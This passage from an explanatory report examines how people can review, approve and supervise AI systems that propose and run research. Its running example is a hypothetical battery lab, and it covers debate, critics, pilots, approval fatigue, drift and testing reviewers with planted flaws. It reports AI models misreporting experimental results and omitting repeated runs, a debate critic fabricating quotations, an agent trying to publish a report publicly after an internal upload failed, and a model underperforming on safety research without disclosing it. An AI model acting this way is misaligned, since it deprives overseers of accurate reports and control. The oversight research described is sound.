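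A laboratory that uses AI reviewers should be even more careful with discussion. In panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, judges in the minority changed their answer 25.1% of the time during discussion, compared with 8.2% for judges in the majority. Requiring a consensus lowered accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%. Discussion did help panels of seven that mixed models. For human reviewers, a sensible compromise is to record everyone's scores first and then use the meeting to check whether anyone has misread the proposal.

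### When an explanation persuades more than it informs

The simplest way to use AI in a review is to ask the AI that made the proposal to explain it. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested how explanations affect people who can't check the answer. They showed high-school graduates eight hard science and mathematics problems from an Indian entrance exam, each with an AI's answer, and half of the answers were wrong. Each type of explanation was tested with 25 participants. The rates for wrong answers below are calculated from the study's other figures.

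| What people saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Judgements correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 61% | 53% | 53.8% |
| Answer and an argument for it | 75% | 58% | 58.3% |
| Answer and the model's full reasoning | 76% | 55% | 60.4% |
| Answer and arguments for and against it | 68% | 47% | 60.4% |

The one-sided explanations raised accuracy by 4.5 percentage points, so Palod and colleagues slightly overstate the case when they call them "persuasive but not informative", although with about 200 judgements per group the rise could be due to chance. The greater concern for a panel is that people accepted more wrong answers with these explanations. Only the arguments for and against reduced that number.

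A study of freelancers by Recchia and colleagues shows more clearly how trust can rise without accuracy. After doing online research, the freelancers were more confident in GPT-4's answers than before, even when the answers were wrong. Yet they were no more accurate than a separate group of ten people who did the research without AI and got 73% right. The researchers suspect confirmation bias, with people finding support for some detail of the AI's answer and becoming more confident in its conclusion. A chemist who confirms that the glass conducts ions could likewise become too confident in the whole proposal.

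Explanations sometimes help people judge an AI's answers. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) tested them on questions from the LSAT, the American law school entrance exam. People who saw the AI's explanation got 72.5% right, compared with 48.5% for those who saw only its answer. They also recovered from 47.5% of the AI's errors, compared with 27.5%. The explanations probably helped because an LSAT question contains everything needed to check the reasoning. Research proposals are harder to check because they refer to papers, materials and equipment that the reader can't see. Providing sources can partly make up for this. *PaperTrail* (2026) describes earlier research in which explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, while sources they could check reduced their reliance on the wrong ones.

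### A critique from a second model

The laboratory can ask another model to find fault with a proposal instead of asking the proposer to defend it. The panel then reads the proposal and the critic's written objections. In 2022, Saunders and colleagues showed that AI critiques helped people find flaws in summaries. In 2024, McAleese and colleagues showed that they also helped people find flaws in computer code, though the critics sometimes invented problems.

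*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) examines when a critic helps a weaker model judge a stronger model's solutions to programming problems or visual logic puzzles. Some judges read only the stronger model's defence of its solution, while others also heard from a critic. In three of five pairs of models, the critic improved the judge's score by 7 to 16 points, on a measure that gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong solutions. Most of the benefit came from the critic's first message, so the panel may not need a long exchange.

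In the other two pairs, the critic made no difference. It was no better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge often summarised the critic's opinion instead of checking it. In one pair, the judge did its own checking in 67% to 82% of its correct verdicts when it had no critic, but in only 16% to 31% when it had one. Elasky and colleagues therefore recommend testing in advance whether the critic is better than the judge alone and whether the judge checks what the critic says. Their judges were all AI models, but a tired chemist could also start summarising objections instead of checking them.

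A critic may also learn to win dishonestly. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), which trained models with an AI judge's feedback, one critic routinely fabricated quotations or falsely said that its opponent had misread the question, and the judge was easily swayed. A simple program can check whether a quotation appears in a proposal, but not whether the critic has invented a chemical reaction.

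Even an honest critique can reduce the value of having several reviewers. In a very small test in *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026), four people used the same AI critique to rate a conference paper. They gave it 5, 5, 5 and 6, while the original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. Nobody knows which ratings were better. But if four reviewers agree because they read the same critique, their four votes give little more information than one. The laboratory could avoid this by showing the critique only after reviewers have recorded a first score, or by giving it to only half of them.

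### A debate before a human judge

In a debate, two equally capable models argue for opposite answers and a person decides which one is right. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed this in 2018, hoping that lying convincingly would be harder than exposing a lie. The chemists might read one model's case that the glass will beat the coating and the other's case that it won't.

Early results on debate depended on who could see the evidence. In 2022, Parrish and colleagues found that one or two rounds of debate didn't help people answer hard questions about a text. In 2023, Michael and colleagues had human debaters argue about a story that the judge couldn't read. Judges were right 84% of the time, against 74% when a single expert argued for one answer. In 2024, Khan and colleagues used AI debaters in a similar set-up, and human judges were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% without a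 debate. But the debaters could quote from a text that contained the answer, and a proposed experiment has no such text because nobody has run it yet.

More recent studies removed the hidden text. In another experiment by Recchia and colleagues, 192 people each answered four difficult questions with help from GPT-3.5, which was right on three of the four. Half of them first read GPT-3.5's arguments for both possible answers. This group was right 73% of the time, compared with 69% for the others, a difference too small to rule out chance. The arguments improved accuracy where the AI was wrong, although the researchers had not planned that comparison. This is still encouraging for a panel, since review matters most when the AI is wrong.

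Carro and colleagues used stronger debaters, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. Each had three turns of up to 100 words to defend a true or a false statement about a development such as supersonic aircraft. Judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it. When a single AI argued for one answer, their accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

The improvement from debate looks larger than it is. The researchers gave about half of the judges a false belief about the topic beforehand, and judges in the debate group started almost nine points below the 50% expected from guessing. A debate that only confused them into guessing would have raised their accuracy to 50%, and their final 57.6% is a modest result for a choice between two answers. Those figures are for human judges, and the results for AI judges were mixed. After reading the debates, Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%,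 while GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%. A laboratory shouldn't assume that an AI judge can take the chemists' place.

### How far these tests resemble research

All the questions in these experiments had a known right answer, but two research proposals can both be good, and their worth depends partly on what the laboratory wants. The judges were also mostly non-experts, while the chemists have years of relevant experience. That experience might protect the chemists from weak arguments, or make them more attached to their own theories.

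A debate can bring out evidence that already exists, but if only an experiment can settle the question, both debaters would be guessing. A good critic could, for example, correct the misreadings and gaps in knowledge behind some of the disagreements in TASTE. Elasky and colleagues hope critics will also expose hidden assumptions in scientific proposals, but they say their experiments don't test this. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* raises a similar objection to tests of AI researchers, which mostly use narrow tasks with easily verified results.

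### A pilot experiment before full approval

A pilot gives the panel some data instead of another argument, and lets it approve a small test without committing to the whole project. Suppose the laboratory has ten unusual proposals, each with a 20% chance of working, and a full experiment takes ten weeks of bench time. Suppose also that a one-week pilot would pass 80% of the ideas that work and 20% of those that don't.

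Without pilots, the laboratory would spend 100 weeks to get an average of two successes, or 50 weeks per success. With pilots, it would spend an average of 42 weeks, ten on the small tests and 32 on the 3.2 ideas that pass, and get 1.6 successes, or about 26 weeks per success. The chemists could see that the glass passed without understanding why it works.

This depends on the proposer reporting the pilot honestly. An idea that passes a pilot run once has a 50% chance of working. If the proposer ran each pilot three times and reported only the best result, that chance would fall to 34%.

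*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) summarises a test by the research organisation Epoch AI. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each had 3,000 hours of processor time to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that the models had not seen. Sol's method achieved 15% of the human method's gain after an adjustment for Sol's slower training, and Fable 5's achieved no improvement.

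Both models' write-ups overstated the results. The models had repeated almost identical training runs, which can make a useless method look better by chance, and their records show they recognised this. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the trained model), but its write-up mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's omitted them. Both write-ups also gave detailed accounts of mechanisms that did little, and barely acknowledged the existing work behind them.

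Owen and Bye say that the write-ups weren't directly untrue. A panel that split them into claims and checked each one could therefore have found nothing wrong. The reviewers needed the records of the runs to see what the models had left out. For a pilot, the panel should fix the number of runs and the measure of success in advance, and equipment or software outside the proposer's control should record every run.

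Pilots are also likely to miss rare dangers. If each cell has a one in 100 chance of catching fire, a pilot with five cells will have no fires 95% of the time. A dangerous procedure may be dangerous on a small scale too, so the pilot needs approval. Some projects have no useful small version. Engineers could test one of the accelerator's magnets, but a flaw in how the parts work together might appear only after they had built the whole machine.

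### Ten hours for 30 proposals

Suppose the battery panel has ten hours of reviewers' time for its 30 proposals. It could spend 20 minutes on each, spend 100 minutes on each of six chosen at random, or skim all 30 for ten minutes each and then spend 50 minutes on each of the six that look best. More time should improve judging accuracy, but nobody has measured by how much, so the values of ρ here are invented. The last two columns give worth in standard deviations above the average proposal, under the same bell-curve assumptions.

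| Use of the ten hours | ρ | Worth if the panel funds one | Average worth if it funds five |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 30 for 20 minutes | 0.30 | 0.61 | 0.43 |
| Six at random for 100 minutes | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.13 |
| All 30 for 10 minutes, then the best six for 50 | 0.25, then 0.45 | about 0.83 | about 0.44 |

If the panel can fund only one proposal, reading six closely works about as well as reading all 30 quickly. If it can fund five, the close reading barely helps it pick good work, because it rejects only one of the six. The two-stage plan works best when the panel funds one proposal, and about as well as the quick reading when it funds five.

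For a panel with five places, the advantage of the two-stage plan is safety, since someone reads every funded proposal closely. Suppose one of the 30 proposals is harmful, and reviewers notice the harm 30% of the time in a 20-minute reading and 80% of the time in a close reading. If harm is unrelated to how good a proposal looks, the panel has about a 12% chance of funding the harmful proposal with the quick reading alone and about a 3% chance with the two-stage plan.

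The panel should skim the proposals itself, because taking the top six from the AI's ranking would let the AI reject the other 24. The aids that need a second model fit better in the later stage. A debate as long as those Carro and colleagues used is about 600 words and takes around three minutes to read. The panel could read one for each of the six and still have most of the 50 minutes left to check the claims in it.

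The plan fails if the extra time doesn't improve anyone's judgement, and the freelancers' experience with 20 minutes of research suggests that it might not. If ρ stayed at 0.25 after the close reading, the best-looking proposal would be worth 0.51 standard deviations above average, less than the 0.61 from giving every proposal 20 minutes. The chemists could check whether the extra time helps by scoring each proposal after the skim and again after the close reading, and later comparing both scores with the results.

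## Keeping the carrying out of research separate from proposing it

The panel's decision matters only if the executor does what the panel approved. Suppose the chemists fund an experiment that compares ten coated cells with ten uncoated ones at 25 °C. If the proposer also runs the experiment, it can drop the uncoated cells, raise the temperature or try another coating, and then write the report itself. A separate executor has to work from the approved document. If the document doesn't give the charging rate, the executor has to ask for it before starting the work.

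### People, automated laboratories and AI agents

When technicians do the work, a person must understand each step well enough to carry it out. A technician can refuse to heat a sealed cell, or stop when a powder gives off an unexpected smell. But work done by people is slow, and people depart from plans too. Some researchers in the Stanford study used an AI judge instead of the planned human raters.

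An automated laboratory that runs a fixed protocol doesn't deviate from it and can work overnight. Most of the time it takes is spent at the start, because someone has to specify every volume, temperature and waiting time. That effort is worthwhile for a hundred similar coatings but perhaps not for one experiment on an unfamiliar glass. The machines will run a dangerous protocol as reliably as a safe one, so the panel has to spot any danger in the written protocol.

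Automating a laboratory doesn't guarantee that proposing research is kept separate from carrying it out. *Towards Robot Scientists for autonomous scientific discovery* describes a laboratory in which software forms hypotheses, robots test them and the results shape the next hypotheses. One such system independently identified functional genes in yeast metabolism, according to *The more you automate, the less you see*. In such a laboratory, people control which experiments are run only if the software can't send a protocol to the robots without their consent.

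AI agents are the fastest at carrying out research that consists of computing. *The more you automate, the less you see* lists several systems, including The AI Scientist and Agent Laboratory, that both generate hypotheses and run experiments in computer science. *Benefits and Risks of Using AI Agents in Research* reports a claim by the developers of otto-SR, an agent that reviews scientific literature, that it did the equivalent of twelve work years of systematic reviews in two days. But an agent can write new code at any point, so an approved plan restrains it only if something outside the agent enforces the plan's limits.

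*AutoResearchClaw* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system with limits of this kind. It takes a research idea from literature search to finished paper. Its experiments run in a sealed software environment with a time limit and no network access, and the code it writes can't alter the program that reports the measurements. These controls make it hard for the system to leak data or rewrite a score, but they don't stop it from running a pointless experiment.

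With an executor this fast, waiting for human approval can take longer than the work itself. AutoResearchClaw has 23 stages. If a person took two hours to answer each request, approval at every stage would add 46 hours to a run, and approval at six stages would add 12.

### Robin's search for an eye drug

FutureHouse's Robin is a clear example of AI proposing research and people carrying it out. *Robin* (Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues, 2025) describes using the system to look for drugs against dry age-related macular degeneration, a major cause of blindness. Robin suggested helping a layer of cells at the back of the eye clear away debris, a process called phagocytosis.

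| Step | What Robin did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| Choose an approach | Reviewed 151 papers, proposed ten disease mechanisms with a laboratory test for each, and ranked them | Named the disease |
| Choose drugs | Reviewed about 400 papers, then proposed and ranked 30 existing drugs or combinations | Took the top five |
| Test the drugs | Outlined the experiment | Grew the cells, changed one material and ran the experiment |
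| Analyse the data | Measured each drug's effect | Uploaded the data, specified the type of analysis and checked the result |
| Investigate the best drug | Proposed measuring gene activity and interpreted the data | Ran the experiment and prepared the data |
| Try again | Proposed new drugs and analysed the results | Tested ten of them |

The first round pointed to the compound Y-27632. The second produced a stronger candidate, ripasudil, which doctors in Japan already use for glaucoma. Nature Asia notes that Robin's suggestions still need preclinical tests and clinical trials.

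People had less influence over the choice of drugs than it might seem from the table, because they took the top five entries in the AI's ranking. Experts had influenced that ranking earlier by comparing pairs of hypotheses, and another model used their comparisons to write instructions for Robin's AI judge. On average, 7.25 of the judge's top ten hypotheses were also in the experts' top ten. The judge was more consistent than the experts, though not necessarily more accurate. When shown the same pair again, it made the same choice 88% of the time, compared with 61% for the experts.

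Robin had suggested feeding the cells fragments of light-sensing cells, the material these cells clear away in the eye. The researchers who ran the experiment used fluorescent beads instead because they had them available, so the experiment measured how well the cells took up beads. Robin writes outlines, not protocols that a laboratory can follow exactly, so somebody has to make choices like this between approval and execution.

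Robin also analysed the results of its own proposals. It found that ripasudil increased phagocytosis 7.5-fold, while a human analysis of the same experiment gave 1.75-fold. The later Nature paper gives 1.89-fold, according to Clinical Laboratory International's *Co-Scientist and Robin AI agents deliver validated leukaemia and eye disease drug* (2026). All three figures favour the drug, but a panel deciding whether to pay for the next stage might care a great deal about the difference between Robin's figure and the human one. A laboratory that separates proposing from executing should therefore also have someone other than the proposer analyse the data.

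The trade magazine also quotes the Nature paper's estimate that Robin cut the "cognitive labour" of a discovery cycle from 872–937 human hours to less than two. The estimate doesn't include the bench work, where the cells alone had to grow for seven days after they covered the plate. Rodriques, Hinks and colleagues (2025), in *Demonstrating end-to-end scientific discovery with Robin*, say the whole project took two and a half months, from the idea for Robin to submitting the paper.

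If the estimate is roughly right, careful review would take little time by comparison. A panel that spent 20 hours reviewing the 30 drugs would raise the total from two hours to 22, still less than 3% of the time Robin is said to replace. Skipping the review would hardly speed up a project that has to wait a week for cells to grow.

### What people can approve

An approver can consent to anything from a year's research to a single movement of a robot arm.

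| What the panel approves | Example | What the executor still decides |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda | Study the electrode interface for a year | Which hypotheses to test and how |
| Plan | Test whether an oxide coating lowers resistance | Materials, number of cells and procedure |
| Protocol | Make ten coated and ten uncoated cells by the listed steps and measure them at 25 °C | Very little, unless something goes wrong |
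| Budget | Use up to six weeks of bench time | What to use the time for |
| Every action | Heat this sample to 300 °C now | Nothing |

A laboratory can let the same AI agent propose research and carry it out. *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026) describes an agent that researched neural network design under an agenda and a budget. People wrote a brief with the scientific question, the design constraints, and limits on model size and computing. They also prohibited certain actions, such as running more than one job at a time. The agent chose the hypotheses, wrote the code and interpreted the results. When progress levelled off, people amended the brief to favour structural changes over adjustments to settings.

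This much freedom is reasonable when a bad experiment only wastes computing time. The battery laboratory works with flammable materials, so its panel should approve the protocol for any work at the bench. The panel could still let the proposer decide how to use a monthly budget for simulations.

### How often to ask

Broad consent leaves many decisions open, but frequent requests can lead people to approve without thinking. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this "approval fatigue". Claude Code is the company's programming agent, which can ask for permission before it runs a command or changes a file.

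Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests but reject 39% of the whole plans Claude presents. Most commands are harmless, so the 97% doesn't prove that people have stopped reading. An experiment with 1,053 paid testers is better evidence. Partway through each session, the request on the screen was replaced with a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of the testers rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

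Anthropic published these results in support of a product that replaces most requests with an automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers were also not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose and may have been less careful than usual. Still, Anthropic found that 62% of users had chosen to see fewer requests, either by bypassing permission checks or by telling Claude Code not to ask again about a type of command.

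The higher rejection rate for plans is encouraging, but users may reject a plan because they want something else, not because they found a mistake. *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent* (2026) cites a study in which people trusted plausible-looking plans too readily. It recommends putting human checkpoints at irreversible steps instead of routine ones. Of the published agent workflows it examined, 36% included human approval, mostly before actions that were destructive, involved money or affected outside systems.

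Constant requests would also use up the time the battery panel needs to choose proposals. If each of its five funded projects produced 200 requests, and each took 30 seconds to read, the panel would spend more than eight hours on them, which is most of the ten hours it had for reviewing all 30 proposals.

Liu and colleagues tested different amounts of human involvement on ten machine-learning topics. They counted a paper as acceptable if it scored at least 5 out of 10. Their published acceptance rates leave out topics that produced no valid paper, so the last column here counts acceptable papers out of all ten topics.

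| Where people intervened | Valid papers | Acceptable papers, of ten topics |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 8 | 2 |
| Three fixed checkpoints | 10 | 5 |
| Three points before the results | 8 | 3 |
| Three points after the results | 6 | 3 |
| Six chosen points before and after | 8 | 7 |
| Every boundary between phases | 7 | 3 |
| Every stage | 10 | 5 |

Intervening at six points produced the largest number of acceptable papers. Liu and colleagues think approvals at routine stages added noise but no information. Ten topics are too few to be sure, since a difference between seven and five acceptable papers could easily be chance. The paper also gives conflicting counts of the interventions. One count is six for the chosen points and 23 for every stage, and the other is 19 and 29, so the difference in human effort may have been small.

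The people in this study did more than say yes or no. For one topic, they cut an experiment from 240 combinations of conditions to a feasible 60. For another, the fully automatic version got identical results for all eight methods it compared and still wrote a paper. Its automated check accepted the numbers because they were real measurements. In the six-point version, people told the system to check whether the methods gave different results. The study therefore supports concentrating expert help at a few points, but it doesn't show how much approval alone would achieve. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) cites studies of three other systems in which agents also did better with a person involved than on their own.

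*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also accepts that people can't approve every action in a long chain. It recommends choosing which actions need approval by how risky, reversible and sensitive they are. In the battery laboratory, the executor might need consent to order a toxic chemical, heat a sealed cell or start work on a new material, but not to repeat a measurement.

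### How work drifts from what the panel approved

Drift often starts with a practical problem. Robin's researchers used beads because that was what they had. An AI agent can solve a problem in a way that nobody would have approved. In one case inside Anthropic, an upload to an internal drive failed, and Claude tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site, but an automated check blocked it. Someone who had approved "share the report" might have thought the instruction was clear.

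Some systems change direction by design. If an experiment fails badly, AutoResearchClaw can go back and choose a new hypothesis. *Artificial Intelligence for Discovery in Life Sciences* describes SAGA, a system that can revise its goal when early results suggest that the original one is unproductive. Good scientists also change direction, but if the panel approved a coating experiment and the executor has moved on to glass, the panel's judgement of the coating is no longer relevant.

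Drift can also come from a series of small changes. Suppose the executor may adjust the temperature by up to 5 °C without asking. Eleven increases of 5 °C would turn an approved test at 25 °C into the misleading hot test at 80 °C. The laboratory should therefore compare each revised protocol with the one the panel approved, not with the previous version.

Separating execution from proposal requires a written protocol that fixes the hypothesis, materials, number of cells, measurement and stopping conditions. The protocol should also list acceptable substitutions. For example, the executor might be allowed to buy the same oxide from another supplier but not to use a different oxide. A vague protocol makes drift hard to identify, because almost anything the executor does could fit it.

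Spending limits help when the protocol has missed something. If the panel releases two of the six weeks of bench time and sees the first measurements before releasing the rest, an experiment that has gone wrong can waste only two weeks. The limit should cover whatever could be wasted or cause harm, such as money, computing time, cells or grams of a flammable solvent. It has to be in a system the executor can't change. However, a limit doesn't show whether the executor is doing the right work, and an agent can do a lot of damage with few resources.

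Important changes should go back to the panel. *MatHarness* (2026) gives examples from an AI-run project in computational materials science. People approved additional sets of validation calculations, moved computing time from one series of calculations to another, and widened the scope of the paper's main claim. The paper counts these decisions separately from the one-time work of building the system's abilities, and predicts that this work will take up a smaller share of the effort in later projects.

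The battery laboratory could require new approval for any change to the hypothesis, the measurement, the hazards or the budget, and only record other changes. Under this rule, Robin's beads would have needed approval because they changed what the experiment measured. The request should show the old and new versions side by side and include any results so far, so that the panel can notice if an executor that has seen disappointing results asks for a new measurement because it gives a more favorable one.

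When asked to renew approval, the panel may find it hard to refuse if the laboratory has already spent five weeks on the project. The chemists could ask themselves whether they would fund the remaining work if someone proposed it today, regardless of what has already been spent.

An executor can also follow the protocol but do the work badly. In November 2026, OpenAI reported that one of its models did worse work on some safety research without disclosing it. If an executor made poor coatings, the panel might conclude that coatings don't work. A protocol can reduce this risk by including a sample with a known result. If the executor can't reproduce that result, the chemists shouldn't trust its failure with the new coating.

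### Loosening approval in stages

A laboratory may want to start with close supervision and relax it as the AI proves reliable. Utah is testing this approach with Nolla Health's AI, which prescribes acne treatments. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes three stages. For the first 100 patients, a physician approves every prescription before it is issued. In the second stage, which runs to 500 patients, the AI issues prescriptions by itself and a physician reviews them daily. After that, a physician checks a sample every week. The pilot ends on 5 October 2027.

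The AI can choose only from treatments approved in advance, and it doesn't handle severe acne or prescribe oral drugs. These limits matter because 100 cases provide little evidence about rare errors. If a physician found no serious errors in 100 prescriptions, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 3%. If there were none in 500, it could be as high as about 0.6%. Error rates like these may be acceptable for a skin cream but not for an experiment that could start a fire.

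In an earlier Utah pilot, an AI from the company Doctronic renews existing prescriptions. A physician checks the first 250 renewals in each class of drug, and then about 10% at random, according to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*. At the 10% rate, the AI would have to make seven serious errors before a physician was more likely than not to have seen at least one of them. About three months after the launch, a practitioner still had to authorise every request, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. The office had received no reports of serious safety incidents, but it didn't yet have robust evidence of benefits because it had left most of those measurements to later phases.

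Research would need a different schedule. At 20 experiments a year, the battery laboratory would take five years to reach its 100th case and 25 years to reach its 500th. Its developers would probably have replaced the proposer several times by then, and an old model's record is weak evidence about a new one. Experiments also differ from one another more than acne prescriptions do. A good record with coatings does little to predict performance with a new glass, so the laboratory should keep a separate count for each type of experiment, as the renewal pilot does for each drug.

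The bigger difference is that a physician can usually judge a prescription on the day the AI writes it. Nolla Health says that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of its AI's recommendations in real cases. That agreement is useful evidence because clinicians have guidelines and long experience with the same treatments. It is unclear how accurately reviewers can judge a new research idea, and the result that could show whether they were right may be months away. If experiments take six months, a laboratory that funds five every quarter will have funded ten before it sees its first result.

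A high approval rate is therefore a poor reason to loosen control. AutoResearchClaw has a feature that pauses less often at stages where the researcher has usually approved. This saves time if the researcher approved because the requests were good, but if the researcher had stopped reading them, it gives the AI more freedom based on approvals that were not real checks. Before loosening control, the laboratory should test whether its reviewers are paying attention, for example by planting flaws in some requests.

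A lab could loosen control over execution sooner than control over proposals, because it can check the same day whether the executor used the right materials and stayed within its limits. Its chemists might approve each step of the first 20 coating runs, review the records daily for the next 50, and then check a random sample. They would still choose the hypotheses themselves. They would also still approve dangerous steps in advance, because reviewing the records afterward can't prevent a fire.

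For proposals, the laboratory could count only experiments whose results have arrived, and limit how many experiments can be waiting for results at once. It could set the limit at five for a new type of experiment and raise it to ten if the first results are good. This would slow the laboratory down at first, but a mistaken belief about glass could then affect only five experiments before the chemists had a chance to discover it.

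## Testing whether approval makes a difference

A laboratory can keep complete records of who approved what without knowing whether the approvals changed anything. To find out, it first has to decide what would make an approval meaningful. Much of the thinking on this question comes from a debate about weapons.

### Two conditions for meaningful control

Many campaigners and governments have argued that people must keep "meaningful human control" over autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human intervention. The phrase spread before anyone had explained in detail what it meant. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) proposed two necessary conditions for such control, tracking and tracing. They argue that a person's presence isn't enough, because someone can be present and still only press a button by reflex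 whenever a light comes on.

Tracking means that the whole system, including the people in it, responds to the relevant facts and to people's moral reasons, both in situations that arose and in those that didn't. In one of the paper's examples, a program sorted photographs of wolves and huskies correctly by looking for snow in the background, so it would have called a husky in the snow a wolf. The battery panel meets this condition if it approves a sound coating experiment and would have rejected the same document with the uncoated cells left out. A panel that approves whatever is well written could have an excellent record for years, as long as the well-written proposals happened to be sound.

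Tracing means that at least one person understands what the system can do and accepts that others may hold them responsible for its effects. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe programmers who know a weapon's limits but leave responsibility to the commanders, who accept it but overestimate the weapon. In the laboratory, the developer might know that the proposer exaggerates pilot data, while the chemists who sign the approvals do not.

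A signature shows who is responsible, but not whether they used any judgement. Someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin is still responsible for the result, and so would be a panel that funded five proposals by lot. Therefore, tracking is mainly what needs a test.

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) lists four conditions for effective oversight that can be used to look for the cause when a panel fails: causal power, epistemic access (being able to know what matters), self-control and fitting intentions. The battery panel has causal power because nothing starts without its consent. It may lack epistemic access to the glass proposal, and its self-control may fade by the 25th document. A chemist who mainly wants a favourite method funded lacks fitting intentions. More reading time would help with some of these problems, but not with the chemist's intentions.

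### What European law requires

The current text of the European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, interpret its output, overrule it and stop it. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what a machine recommends.

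The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for AI used in listed sensitive areas, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by certain EU safety laws.

Even then, most AI systems that propose research will probably fall outside Article 14, because the Act excludes AI developed and put into service for "the sole purpose of scientific research and development". Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, reads this exclusion narrowly, so a general-purpose model that also writes emails would not qualify. Pistillo also separates scientific research from research aimed at products, a distinction borrowed from EU chemicals law, where scientific research means work under controlled conditions with less than a tonne of a substance a year. By that analogy, an AI company that uses a model to improve its next product might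 not be exempt. It is unclear whether the exclusion applies when a developer puts a general-purpose model inside a system built only for research.

Even if a proposer comes under the Act, Article 14 applies only if the system counts as high-risk. The law firm Cuatrecasas, in its summary of the Commission's draft guidelines, lists eight sensitive areas, which include employment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure but not research. The battery laboratory would probably have to comply if its AI also ranked job applicants, but not if it only ranked coatings. Under the draft guidelines, involving a person doesn't take a system out of the high-risk category.

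Article 14 is still a useful model because it asks for oversight that works. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) contrasts it with the EU's data protection law, which seems to require only that a person take part in certain decisions. The paper reserves "oversight" for people who monitor a system and can step in, but need not take part in every decision. By this definition, the battery panel is part of the decision process and does not oversee it. The paper warns that a person's involvement can be necessary to a decision without providing real oversight, and that an attentive monitor may protect people better than a careless approver.

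### Green's objection and the replies

Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, doubts that such policies work. Green surveyed 41 of them and found two flaws. First, people are mostly unable to make the corrections the policies require. Second, the policies make faulty algorithms look acceptable, because officials can point to the human who checks them. If something goes wrong, the agency and the company that sold the algorithm can both avoid blame. Frequent overrides don't prove that oversight works, since people may overrule an algorithm when it is right.

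Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all, and to provide evidence that the proposed human oversight works, before adopting it. The public would then review and approve the justification. A research laboratory could similarly test its panel before it buys a proposer, and show the results to its funder or safety board.

One reply is that oversight fails when the conditions it needs are missing, and that designers can supply them. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* takes roughly this view, and offers its four conditions to both critics and supporters of oversight. But supplying them may be hard. The freelancers who received GPT-4's checking questions did no better than the others.

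Another reply is that a law like Article 14 already forbids empty oversight, so an agency with a powerless human checker would be breaking the law and couldn't use it as a defense. This works only if someone can tell empty oversight from real oversight. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025) warn in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* that without concrete standards, almost any arrangement could pass as compliant.

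A panel's value also depends on what the laboratory would do without one. If it would carry out the AI's proposals anyway, a panel that catches 60% of the dangerous ones is clearly better than none. But suppose the safety officer allows three times as many dangerous proposals onto the list because the panel is there to check them. The panel misses 40% of them, and 3 × 0.4 = 1.2, so the laboratory carries out 20% more dangerous work than it would have with no panel. Green's objection is strongest in this case. A laboratory can't know how much to rely on its panel until it has measured what share of dangerous proposals the panel catches.

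Langer and colleagues describe two ways to check whether human oversight works. An auditor can use a checklist, with items such as whether the system has a stop button and whether the overseers have had training. This takes little time, but a panel could satisfy every item and still miss every flaw. An auditor can also watch overseers at work and measure whether they detect bad outputs, which takes far more expertise and money. Langer and colleagues suggest combining the two, for example by running an experiment when the checklist leaves doubt.

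### Planting flawed proposals

The most direct experiment is to give the panel proposals with known flaws. An organiser outside the panel copies a sound proposal, introduces one serious fault, such as a missing comparison group or a test temperature of 80 °C, and adds the copy to the list of genuine proposals in the same format. The chemists know that the laboratory sometimes does this, but not when. After they record their decisions, the organiser removes the planted proposals so that nobody carries them out.

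The laboratory should count a planted proposal as caught only if a reviewer named its flaw in writing. The panel funds five of 30 proposals, so a lottery would reject a planted one 83% of the time. A panel that rejected 17 of 20 flawed proposals would have rejected about as many as a lottery would.

The organiser should also send the sound original to other reviewers, because a panel that finds fault with everything will catch every planted flaw. The result is bad if reviewers approve the sound and flawed versions about equally often. If the true approval rates are 80% for sound versions and 40% for flawed ones, the laboratory needs about 23 reviews of each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. If the rates are 80% and 60%, it needs about 82 of each.

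Estimating the catch rate requires more flaws than most laboratories would expect. For approvers who catch every flaw, the table gives the lowest plausible catch rate at 95% confidence.

| Planted flaws caught | Plausible catch rate |
|---|---|
| 12 of 20 | 36% to 81% |
| 60 of 100 | 50% to 70% |
| 30 of 30 | At least 90% |
| 299 of 299 | At least 99% |

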